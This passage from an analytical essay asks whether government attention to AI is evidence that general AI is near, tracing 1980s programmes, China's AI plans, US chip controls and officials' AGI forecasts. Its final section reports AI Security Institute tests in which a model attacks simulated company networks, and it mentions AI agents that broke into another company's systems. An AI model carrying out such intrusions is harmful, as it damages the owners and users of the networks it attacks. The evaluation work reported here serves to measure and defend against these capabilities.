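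Anyone using the budget to judge the prospects for AI would therefore have taken the cuts of 1986 as bad news for AI, although the deficit caused them. A few years later they would have seen continued spending as a sign of confidence, even though DARPA had given up on machine intelligence.

### The Lighthill report and the opposite mistake

A decade before Alvey, British officials had decided that AI was not worth much money. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess the field. His 1973 report concluded that AI's results had fallen far short of its promises. A central problem was combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at every step faces ten billion possible sequences after ten steps, so a method that solves a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one. Public funding shrank after the report,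 and only a few British universities continued AI research on any scale.

Lighthill's criticism of AI as it stood in 1973 was reasonable, and someone who took the funding cuts to mean that general AI was not close would also have been right. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that the field had little more to offer. The cuts reflected disappointment with what researchers had already done, which was a poor guide to what they would do with better methods and faster computers.

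After the Vietnam War, the US Congress wanted military research to have a clear military use. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical results from AI researchers, and he drastically cut funding for speech recognition when it missed its targets. Speech recognition later became one of the clearest successes of the Strategic Computing Initiative.

British officials cut funding for AI and restored it within ten years, and Japan's announcement was a major reason they restored it. General AI was not close at either time.

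### How much one false alarm proves

The 1980s show that governments sometimes spend heavily on AI when general AI is not near. It is harder to say how often they do. The earlier example, which used invented numbers, assumed a 0.6 probability of a surge in government attention if superintelligence was not coming within five years. We can roughly check that figure against history.

Nobody built general AI in any of the five decades from the 1960s to the 2000s. Governments paid AI a great deal of attention in at least one of them, the 1980s, which suggests a probability of about 1 in 5, or 0.2. The 1960s arguably count as well, because DARPA was then funding AI generously at a few favoured universities, and this would raise the figure to 0.4. With the other invented numbers unchanged, a surge in attention would have these effects on a forecast that starts at 20%:

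| Chance of a surge when superintelligence is not near | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |

Five decades are far too few for a firm estimate of the chance of a false alarm, and any estimate depends on what counts as a surge in attention. The chance is clearly not small, but the 1980s alone can't show that attention is worthless as evidence, since at the lowest of these figures a surge would still change a forecast substantially.

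The British and American programmes were partly reactions to the Japanese one, so the three are closer to a single false alarm than to three separate ones.

The American programme was also small by Pentagon standards. It cost about $100 million a year on average, less than a tenth of 1% of the 1981 defence budget. That was a lot for computer science, but Cooper and his colleagues could support it without risking much if intelligent machines did not arrive. The Manhattan Project cost more than twice as much in total, even before adjusting for inflation. Governments might be much less likely to make a commitment on that scale when a technology is remote, but no AI programme of the 1980s was large enough to test this.

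### Whether the hardware makes today different

Those who think governments are right to be excited this time can reply that the programmes of the 1980s could not have succeeded because computers were far too weak. An account of DARPA's work in War on the Rocks calls computing power the key limiting factor on AI in the years before the programme. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature.

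Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, about 50 billion times as many as the 2 × 10⁷ that computers managed at the end of the 1970s. One of Kahn's most ambitious targets, a trillion operations a second for signal processing by 1990, was still only a millionth of the estimate for the brain. A single modern AI chip can perform more than 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so about a thousand of them would reach that estimate. Estimates of this kind differ enormously, though, and a computer that matches the brain's arithmetic doesn't necessarily match its intelligence.

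Kahn and his colleagues also made an argument based on hardware. They knew that earlier hopes for AI had failed for lack of computing power, and they thought new chips and parallel machines were about to supply it. Computers eventually reached a trillion operations a second, but that did not produce machine intelligence. People in 1983 could not easily have known that they needed another million times as much computing power, or that their methods were also wrong. Nobody today knows exactly how much computing power superintelligence would take, either.

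The abilities of current AI models are a better reason to think that the present is different. In 1983 DARPA was extrapolating from laboratory programs that contained a couple of thousand rules about one narrow subject. Current models can write software, hold a conversation and answer questions on almost any topic. This is good evidence that superintelligence is closer than it was in 1983, but if officials are reacting to the same evidence, their attention is not additional evidence.

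## China's 2017 AI plan and the American response

In 1983 DARPA's director used Japan's computer project to get money from Congress. Since 2016 people in China and the United States have used each other's AI programmes in much the same way. Chinese officials published a national AI plan after a Western program beat the best Go players. Americans calling for a response cited the plan, and the response included restrictions on selling chips to China. Neither government ever said it was acting mainly because of a discovery that general AI was near.

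### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Go had been very hard for computers because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described in 1973. A player usually has a couple of hundred legal moves, so no program can examine every line of play. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the best player in the world, in all three of their games. AlphaGo was a real technical advance, but it could only play Go.

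Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Many writers have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into the space race in 1957, but they disagree about which match it was. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations names the 2016 match, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee names the one against Ke Jie.

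There is little direct evidence that the defeats played a role. The claim comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government and spoke to the New York Times. Quartz and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, both rely on the professors' account, so they add no independent confirmation.

The dates also make it less likely that Ke Jie's defeat caused the plan. On 27 May, the day of his last game, Mozur and Markoff (2017) reported in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* that China was already preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative. The government had also issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. According to CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, officials wrote it to carry out a 2015 economic campaign, begun before AlphaGo was famous. AlphaGo's wins probably helped an existing policy get more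 funding and attention from more senior officials.

According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, although Chinese media reported his defeat. The government was already preparing to spend heavily on AI, so the block was a poor indicator of official interest in it.

The State Council gave several reasons for the plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, AI is "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development". The State Council also hoped that AI would improve care for an ageing population and strengthen national defence. Its targets were mostly economic:

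| Year | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

None of these targets involves general AI. The figures for the core industry imply growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. That is fast for an industry, but someone who expected general AI by 2030 would hardly have planned for slightly slower growth in the years before it. Targets aren't forecasts, though, and officials may have preferred numbers they were likely to reach.

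The Chinese government also had a commercial boom to respond to. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) reports that mid-sized companies were showing off self-driving cars and that the Shanghai metro carried advertisements for English lessons taught by AI.

### The American commission

The Council on Foreign Relations article called for an American "surge of focus and funding" to match the one that followed Sputnik. Its author thought China was still behind the United States and its allies overall, but likely to dominate AI unless American policy changed a great deal.

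In August 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in that year's defence legislation and told it to work out how AI could "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been executive chairman of Google's parent company when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which stood to gain if the government spent more on AI.

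The commission's final report, in March 2021, opened with the warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commission wanted Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Its main concerns were military readiness and economic competition, which would have been good reasons to act even if general AI were fifty years away.

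### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the rule applied to chips that combined high computing power with a fast connection to other chips. The connection threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia's A100 reached. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of the A100 whose connection ran at 400.

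The department justified the controls by saying that China used such technology to produce "advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction", to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. The Chinese government objected that the United States was abusing export controls to protect its lead in technology. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given this view some support three weeks earlier by saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

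Of all the steps in this chain, the controls are the most likely to have rested on private information about AI. They were costly. Nvidia had already warned that a narrower August restriction could cost it about $400 million in sales in one quarter. The controls also came less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a worldwide jump in government attention. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, that August but did not release it until March 2023. A forecaster who took the controls as a sign that AI was about to improve greatly would have been right.

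But officials didn't need to know about GPT-4 to decide on the controls. The commission had recommended a policy of staying ahead in chips 19 months earlier. Researchers had published evidence for years that models improved when trained with more computing power. Ben Buchanan, who was working at the White House in 2022, had described computing power as one of the three basic ingredients of AI in a 2020 paper for CSET. Anyone who had read this work knew the main technical reason for the controls. The decision showed that officials took the research seriously, but it was weak evidence that they had seen anything beyond it.

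### Why two governments are not two signals

The State Council justified its plan partly by noting that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy. The Obama White House had published an AI research strategy in October 2016. American advocates of more spending then cited the Chinese plan. Each government could therefore treat the other's interest as a reason for its own, and both could grow more alarmed without any new research results.

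In the Bayes' rule example, which used invented figures, one surge of attention multiplied the odds by 1.5 and raised the forecast from 20% to 27%. If Washington and Beijing had judged the technology separately, a surge in the second capital would multiply the odds by another 1.5 and raise the forecast to 36%. But if one government follows the other with a probability of 0.95 whether or not superintelligence is coming, the second surge adds no evidence and the forecast should stay at 27%.

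The two governments' judgments about AI are probably partly independent, because each has its own scientists and could in principle decide that its rival is wasting money.

Rivals can also frighten each other by mistake. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was actually ahead. When a congressional commission on China proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, some critics argued that there was very little evidence that China was racing to AGI, and that the proposal might help start such a race. Export controls could have a similar effect, because a Chinese official who doubted the value of advanced AI chips would have had reason to reconsider once the United States was willing to give up sales to keep them out of China.

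Rivalry is a good explanation for subsidies, national plans and export bans, but a much worse one for a government slowing down its own companies, since that would help the other side. Such a slowdown would be better evidence that officials were worried about the technology itself.

### What Chinese leaders emphasise

China is a useful comparison because its leaders see most of the same published results as American officials. If those results plainly showed that general AI was a few years away, one might expect both governments to act accordingly.

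Chinese policy has mostly been about putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which told officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its main targets were for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China should focus on applications and become self-reliant in chips and software.

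Xi made a similar argument in 2018. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* describes a letter in which he praised AI's potential to help the economy, public services and city management. AI improved enormously between 2018 and 2025 but his emphasis barely changed, so it is weak evidence about the state of the technology.

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese leaders expect AGI soon. Those who think they don't can point to the AI Plus targets, which treat AI like electricity, as a technology whose value depends on how widely people use it. They can also point out that in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to have. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would presumably have wanted every chip it could get. The regulators also suspected security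 flaws in the American chips and wanted customers for Chinese ones, but these motives make more sense if the race will be long.

In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. This is weak evidence that China's leaders are seeking AGI, because the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover ordinary chatbots. Firmer evidence is that the Beijing city government has backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and that in February 2025 Xi invited Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek openly aims to build AGI, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET argue that Chinese scientists are pursuing general AI by several routes, including brain-inspired research and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. If they are right, an observer who looks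 only for large language models will underestimate the Chinese effort.

A shortage of chips could also produce a policy like AI Plus. A government that can't train the largest models has good reason to get as much as possible out of smaller ones, even if it thinks AGI is close.

The first reading fits the public record better, mainly because of the regulators' attitude to Nvidia's chips. But that record shows the Chinese government's priorities, and its leaders' private expectations could differ. The record is also poor evidence that AGI is far off, since Beijing might be calm because it knows less than Washington. American officials can examine some American models before release, and Chinese officials presumably can't.

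### The US-China dialogue

In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that Anthropic had recently kept its Mythos model from the public because of what hackers might do with it.

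The Chinese commerce ministry said the first round of US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026), Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Both men were also running the trade negotiations.

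Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing described them as talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that China "respects the US side's wording". The difference in names therefore doesn't show that only the Americans expected superintelligence.

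Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, when he told a New York audience that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

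The rivalry continued in the meantime. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

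Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government put this in a written statement. Xi and Biden had similarly agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI on the trip.

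So far the two governments have only talked, and neither has promised to limit its own AI companies. The incident channel could become more substantial, but Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and agree on how bad an incident must be before one side tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

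The two sides set the next round for 27 November. In the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested they go on to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Triolo's example of an incident worth reporting was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems in July 2026, so both governments would have good reason to want a channel for reporting such incidents even if AI never improved.

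## Officials who said general AI was near, 2024 and 2025

Chinese and American officials gave mostly economic and military reasons for their AI policies, and until 2024 they rarely said that general AI was close. Then a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project" to build general AI, a former White House adviser said he expected it within about four years, and the president of the European Commission said AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. A forecaster should take such statements seriously if the speakers had seen evidence that the public had not. In each case, the public record supports a reasonable guess about where the belief came from.

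### What the White House thought in 2016

In October 2016, after holding four workshops and asking for public comments, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, officials reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and said they agreed. They also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, then 24 years away. Long extracts appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the risks of advanced AI.

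The White House took even this sceptical forecast from others. AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, had written to it that most of the field doubted the prospects of superintelligent AI, and the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had called it decades away at best. Anyone who read those letters and then treated the White House's agreement as further evidence would have counted the same opinion twice.

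The officials concluded that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the right policies for the next several years were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, since work on the safety and security of existing AI would also prepare the government for anything worse. A government can therefore do very little about superintelligence for reasons unrelated to how soon it expects superintelligence to arrive. President Obama told *Wired* that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that later generations would be able to see it coming.

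In 2016 the White House had also asked researchers how it would recognise that general AI was approaching. Some said a single system would handle broader and less structured tasks, and gave the example of a robot that could do all of a household's cleaning as well as a person. Others expected one method to replace the separate techniques then used for different jobs, or expected progress on transfer learning, the ability to apply what a program has learned in one area to another. By 2024 nobody had built the robot, but large language models used one basic method to translate, write software and answer exam questions in law and medicine. They could also often do tasks for which nobody had specifically trained them. An official who checked for the signs listed in 2016 would have had good reason, from public evidence, to forecast an earlier date for general AI.

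### The commission's Manhattan Project

Congressional leaders appoint the 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). In November 2024 the commission sent Congress 32 recommendations, the first of which was to set up "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted in a widely read essay that June that the government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

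The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. According to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the commission gave no specific investment strategies. It also gave no date for AGI.

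The commission's 2024 definition of AGI sets two different standards. AGI would be "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and it would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard by equalling people, but the second is close to superintelligence, so Congress could not have used the definition to tell when the project had succeeded. The commission was still using it in March 2026, in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026).

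The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is a detailed study of chips, cloud computing and Chinese industrial policy, based on a hearing, conversations with experts and public sources. The commission found the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the best logic chips. Critics who searched the annual report's nearly 800 pages found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommended racing to it.

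Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave an opening statement at the hearing on 1 February 2024, according to USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Ngor Luong of CSET, the Georgetown institute, gave written testimony. The commission cited her on how fast Chinese research spending was growing, along with a study she co-wrote which found that most of China's state-backed investment funds fell short of their ambitions. This evidence is useful for understanding industrial competition, but it has no bearing on whether anyone was about to build a general intelligence.

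When the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission published no evidence for this. Critics noticed that the chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a model that never existed. (ChatGPT was the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 at launch.) The error suggests that no AI specialist checked the draft of a report whose main proposal was about AI, though it isn't evidence about how close AGI is.

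The commission could still have had secret evidence, since it received classified briefings that year and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists some of the briefing topics, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance. AI isn't among them, but the list is incomplete. Comments by Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, are a better reason to doubt that the commission had such evidence. He told Axios (2025) that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them that it was ahead.

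Kuiken was arguing for a kind of insurance. He could sensibly want an AGI project without knowing how near AGI was, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. He would hardly have needed this argument if the commission had already seen proof of a Chinese breakthrough.

The commissioners also risked very little by making the recommendation, because Congress would have had to find the money and take the blame for any failure. All 12 voted for the report, but they were voting on 32 recommendations at once, so the vote is weak evidence that each of them had independently concluded that AGI was close.

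### From the recommendation to the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission a year later, in November 2025, when Congress had not created the AGI programme. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, so it is easy to take the mission for the project the commission had asked for.

The commission wanted to acquire AGI before China did, whereas Trump wanted AI to help with research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and his order did not set AGI as a goal. The Department of Energy hoped to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. That is ambitious for science policy, but it would be an oddly modest target for officials who expected machines to match human researchers by 2028. Trump also created the mission by executive order, which can redirect existing resources but can't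 supply large new sums without Congress.

The Genesis Mission is good evidence that the administration thought AI would be useful to scientists. Anyone could have learned in 2025 that AI was useful to scientists by asking those already using it.

By then the commission's researchers were paying more attention to Chinese factories. *Two Loops* warned that China could use openly available models throughout its manufacturing industry, collect data from them and build an advantage that American chip controls might not prevent. This fits poorly with Helberg's description of China as racing to AGI, though a country could pursue both.

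### Where the advice came from

Officials get much of their information about AI from think tanks and consultancies. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a non-profit that Eric Schmidt founded after his AI commission finished its work in 2021. In a January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, SCSP wrote that "the next level of AGI" was expected that year.

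The forecast is milder than it sounds. SCSP took its levels from a scale by Google DeepMind researchers, who classed the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI. A system at the next level, "competent" AGI, would do at least as well as a median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. It is hard to settle whether anyone reached that level in 2025. By the end of that year, the best models could outscore most professionals on many written tests, but they were much worse at learning a job from experience, as a new employee does.

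SCSP cited two sources for its date. One was an essay by its own chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the staff of Schmidt's commission. The other was a blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might start to join the workforce in 2025. In its memo for the president, SCSP turned Altman's cautious remark into a general expectation about AGI. If an official had then repeated the memo in a speech, a listener might reasonably have thought that OpenAI, a national-security think tank and the US government had each reached the same conclusion.

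SCSP used the forecast to argue for several parallel "moonshot" programmes, including an AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area with a general officer in charge. It also wanted the National Security Council to prepare ways to destroy or disrupt hostile AGI systems. Given the scale of these proposals, a reader could easily assume that a lot of technical evidence supported the date.

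RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, gave more careful advice. Its vice-president Jim Mitre testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on 25 March 2025. According to Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, AGI might:

- give one country a sudden "wonder weapon", for example in cyberwarfare
- shift the balance of power between states
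- help non-experts develop dangerous weapons
- act as an independent agent in the world
- cause instability before it even arrives, as countries and companies race to get it first

Mitre asked what the government would do if, in the next few years, a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers as good as the top 1% of humans. He didn't predict that this would happen. He wanted officials to plan for such a case and to understand the technology better, and he pointed out that the government was not the one developing it. His testimony gave senators sound reasons to prepare for AGI but no new information about when it might come.

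Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had already written a report on AI risk for the State Department, published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, asked how the government could run a project to build superintelligence without losing the technology to Chinese spies or losing control of the AI. They talked to people in the AI companies and to former intelligence and special-forces personnel. The security specialists could judge how easily a spy might get into a data centre, but their views weren't independent evidence of when anyone would build superintelligence.

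### "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming"

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, knew the subject well before he entered government and had much better access than most people while in office. *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein interviewed him in March 2025 for "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* reports that Buchanan thought AGI would probably arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he forecast transformative AI before the end of the decade.

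He could have learned about new models before the public did. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test new models before release, and the institute examined OpenAI's o1 before the full version came out that December. But OpenAI had let the public use a preview of o1 since September, so the government's advantage was small.

Buchanan's stated reason relied on public information. He told Klein that one could "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming soon, without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. Researchers had published many such graphs, and Buchanan had stressed the role of computing power in a 2020 paper for CSET, before he joined the White House. He might well have given a similar forecast if he had never worked there.

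The interview's title is a stronger claim than Buchanan made. He had left office, and the new administration had deliberately broken with much of the old one's work. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion of the interview on the website LessWrong, one participant argued that a government is too large and incoherent to know anything complicated, since some teams might understand AGI very well while others wouldn't know where to start. That is a fair description of most governments, so one adviser's belief can't be taken as the government's.

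The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the forecast itself was wrong. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. He listed four abilities that AI still lacked, including reasoning reliably with abstractions and keeping track of individuals without inventing facts about them, and noted that he had published the same list in 2001. He also complained that Klein and Buchanan had ignored signs of a slowdown, especially OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had disappointed many people that February. He argued that AI companies needed the public to believe in AGI to justify their valuations, and that they had fooled many officials who weren't technical experts.

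Models have improved a great deal since then, so GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to later progress. Marcus's deadline of early 2028 has not passed. His suspicion that companies had misled officials is less plausible for Buchanan than for most, because Buchanan had studied AI policy for years. But it is fair to ask whether companies misled the others, and in one case the answer is on record.

### Ursula von der Leyen's "next year"

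In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected it "already next year". She was illustrating how quickly events can make the EU's seven-year budget outdated.

According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, whose complaint The National (2025) reported, the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. A listener might have assumed that the Commission's own scientists had recommended bringing the forecast forward by about 24 years.

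More than 70 scientists then asked her to retract the remark (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). In their letter, which the blogger peberanek (2025) reposted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, they dismissed the three men's claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". By mid-November the letter had more than 200 signatures. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) found it strange that the EU funded so much research and then relied on American chief executives when it made AI policy.

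The critics were right about where the forecast came from, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong. Amodei and Altman see their companies' models before outsiders do, and they may have known more about the coming year than most of the letter's signers. AI did become much better at mathematics and programming in 2026. Nobody can judge von der Leyen's prediction fairly, though, because "approach human reasoning" could describe almost any improvement.

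She had already borrowed words from the AI field in September 2023, when she repeated a sentence from an open letter about the risk of human extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* presents this as a victory for the companies, on the grounds that earlier American and European documents dealt only with proven risks. That slightly overstates the change, since the White House report of 2016 described AI that might leave humans "extinct at worst", although it treated the idea as speculative.

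### Counting one witness four times

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says that AGI is near. To use invented numbers again, suppose he would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and, because he has investors to please, 0.6 if it were false. His statement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises a 20% forecast to 27%. A think tank cites him, an adviser reads the think tank's memo, and a president quotes the adviser. If all three would have repeated his claim whether or not it was true, the forecast should stay at 27%. A listener who treats the four statements as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 1.5 four times and arrive at 56%.

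Officials' statements are easy to mistake for independent evidence because speeches don't cite their sources. Klein told his audience that people in AI companies and government had been giving him the same message for months. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if the officials had been listening to the companies than if the two groups had reached their views separately.

Officials might object that they do more than repeat what companies tell them. Their own experts can reject a bad forecast, and a politician who makes a wild prediction risks looking foolish. If an official would repeat the chief executive's forecast with probability 0.8 when it was right and 0.6 when it was wrong, the repetition should raise the probability that the forecast is right from 27% to 33%.

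This defence is most convincing for Buchanan, who could judge the graphs for himself and risked his reputation on a date that people will be able to check. It is weakest for von der Leyen, because the disclosed basis for her claim was the statements of three executives. She did receive a public rebuke, but it came six months after the speech and she probably hadn't expected it.

Officials who want to subsidise data centres or avoid regulating them can also benefit from saying that AGI is near. AI Now Institute argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead in the race to AGI, and that talk of AGI also gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI already does.

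The public learns more from an official who contradicts the companies than from one who agrees with them. After leaving the White House, Buchanan could have said that the models he knew about were much less impressive than their makers claimed, which the public couldn't have learned from a company blog. That he didn't is slight evidence that the companies weren't exaggerating what they had at the start of 2025.

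## Claude Mythos, the agent break-ins and the official response in 2026

Most officials who spoke about general AI in 2024 and 2025 were passing on forecasts. In April 2026 they had a particular model to react to. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. The White House had spent the previous year mocking fears about AI safety. By early June the president had signed an order on testing models before release, and ten days later his government barred foreigners from using two AI models.

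If government attention is ever good evidence about AI, it should be in this case, because officials saw some of these models before the public did and some of the steps they took required sacrifices.

### What Mythos could do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

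Each exercise tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several computers. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it. AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, a large improvement over the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was already getting halfway with an average of 16.

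The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least take over small, weakly defended business networks, but couldn't tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, but a newer version soon passed it. In AISI's results from May, the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

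An official who had followed AISI's work would have been worried about AI's hacking ability well before April. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate.

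### From mockery to an executive order

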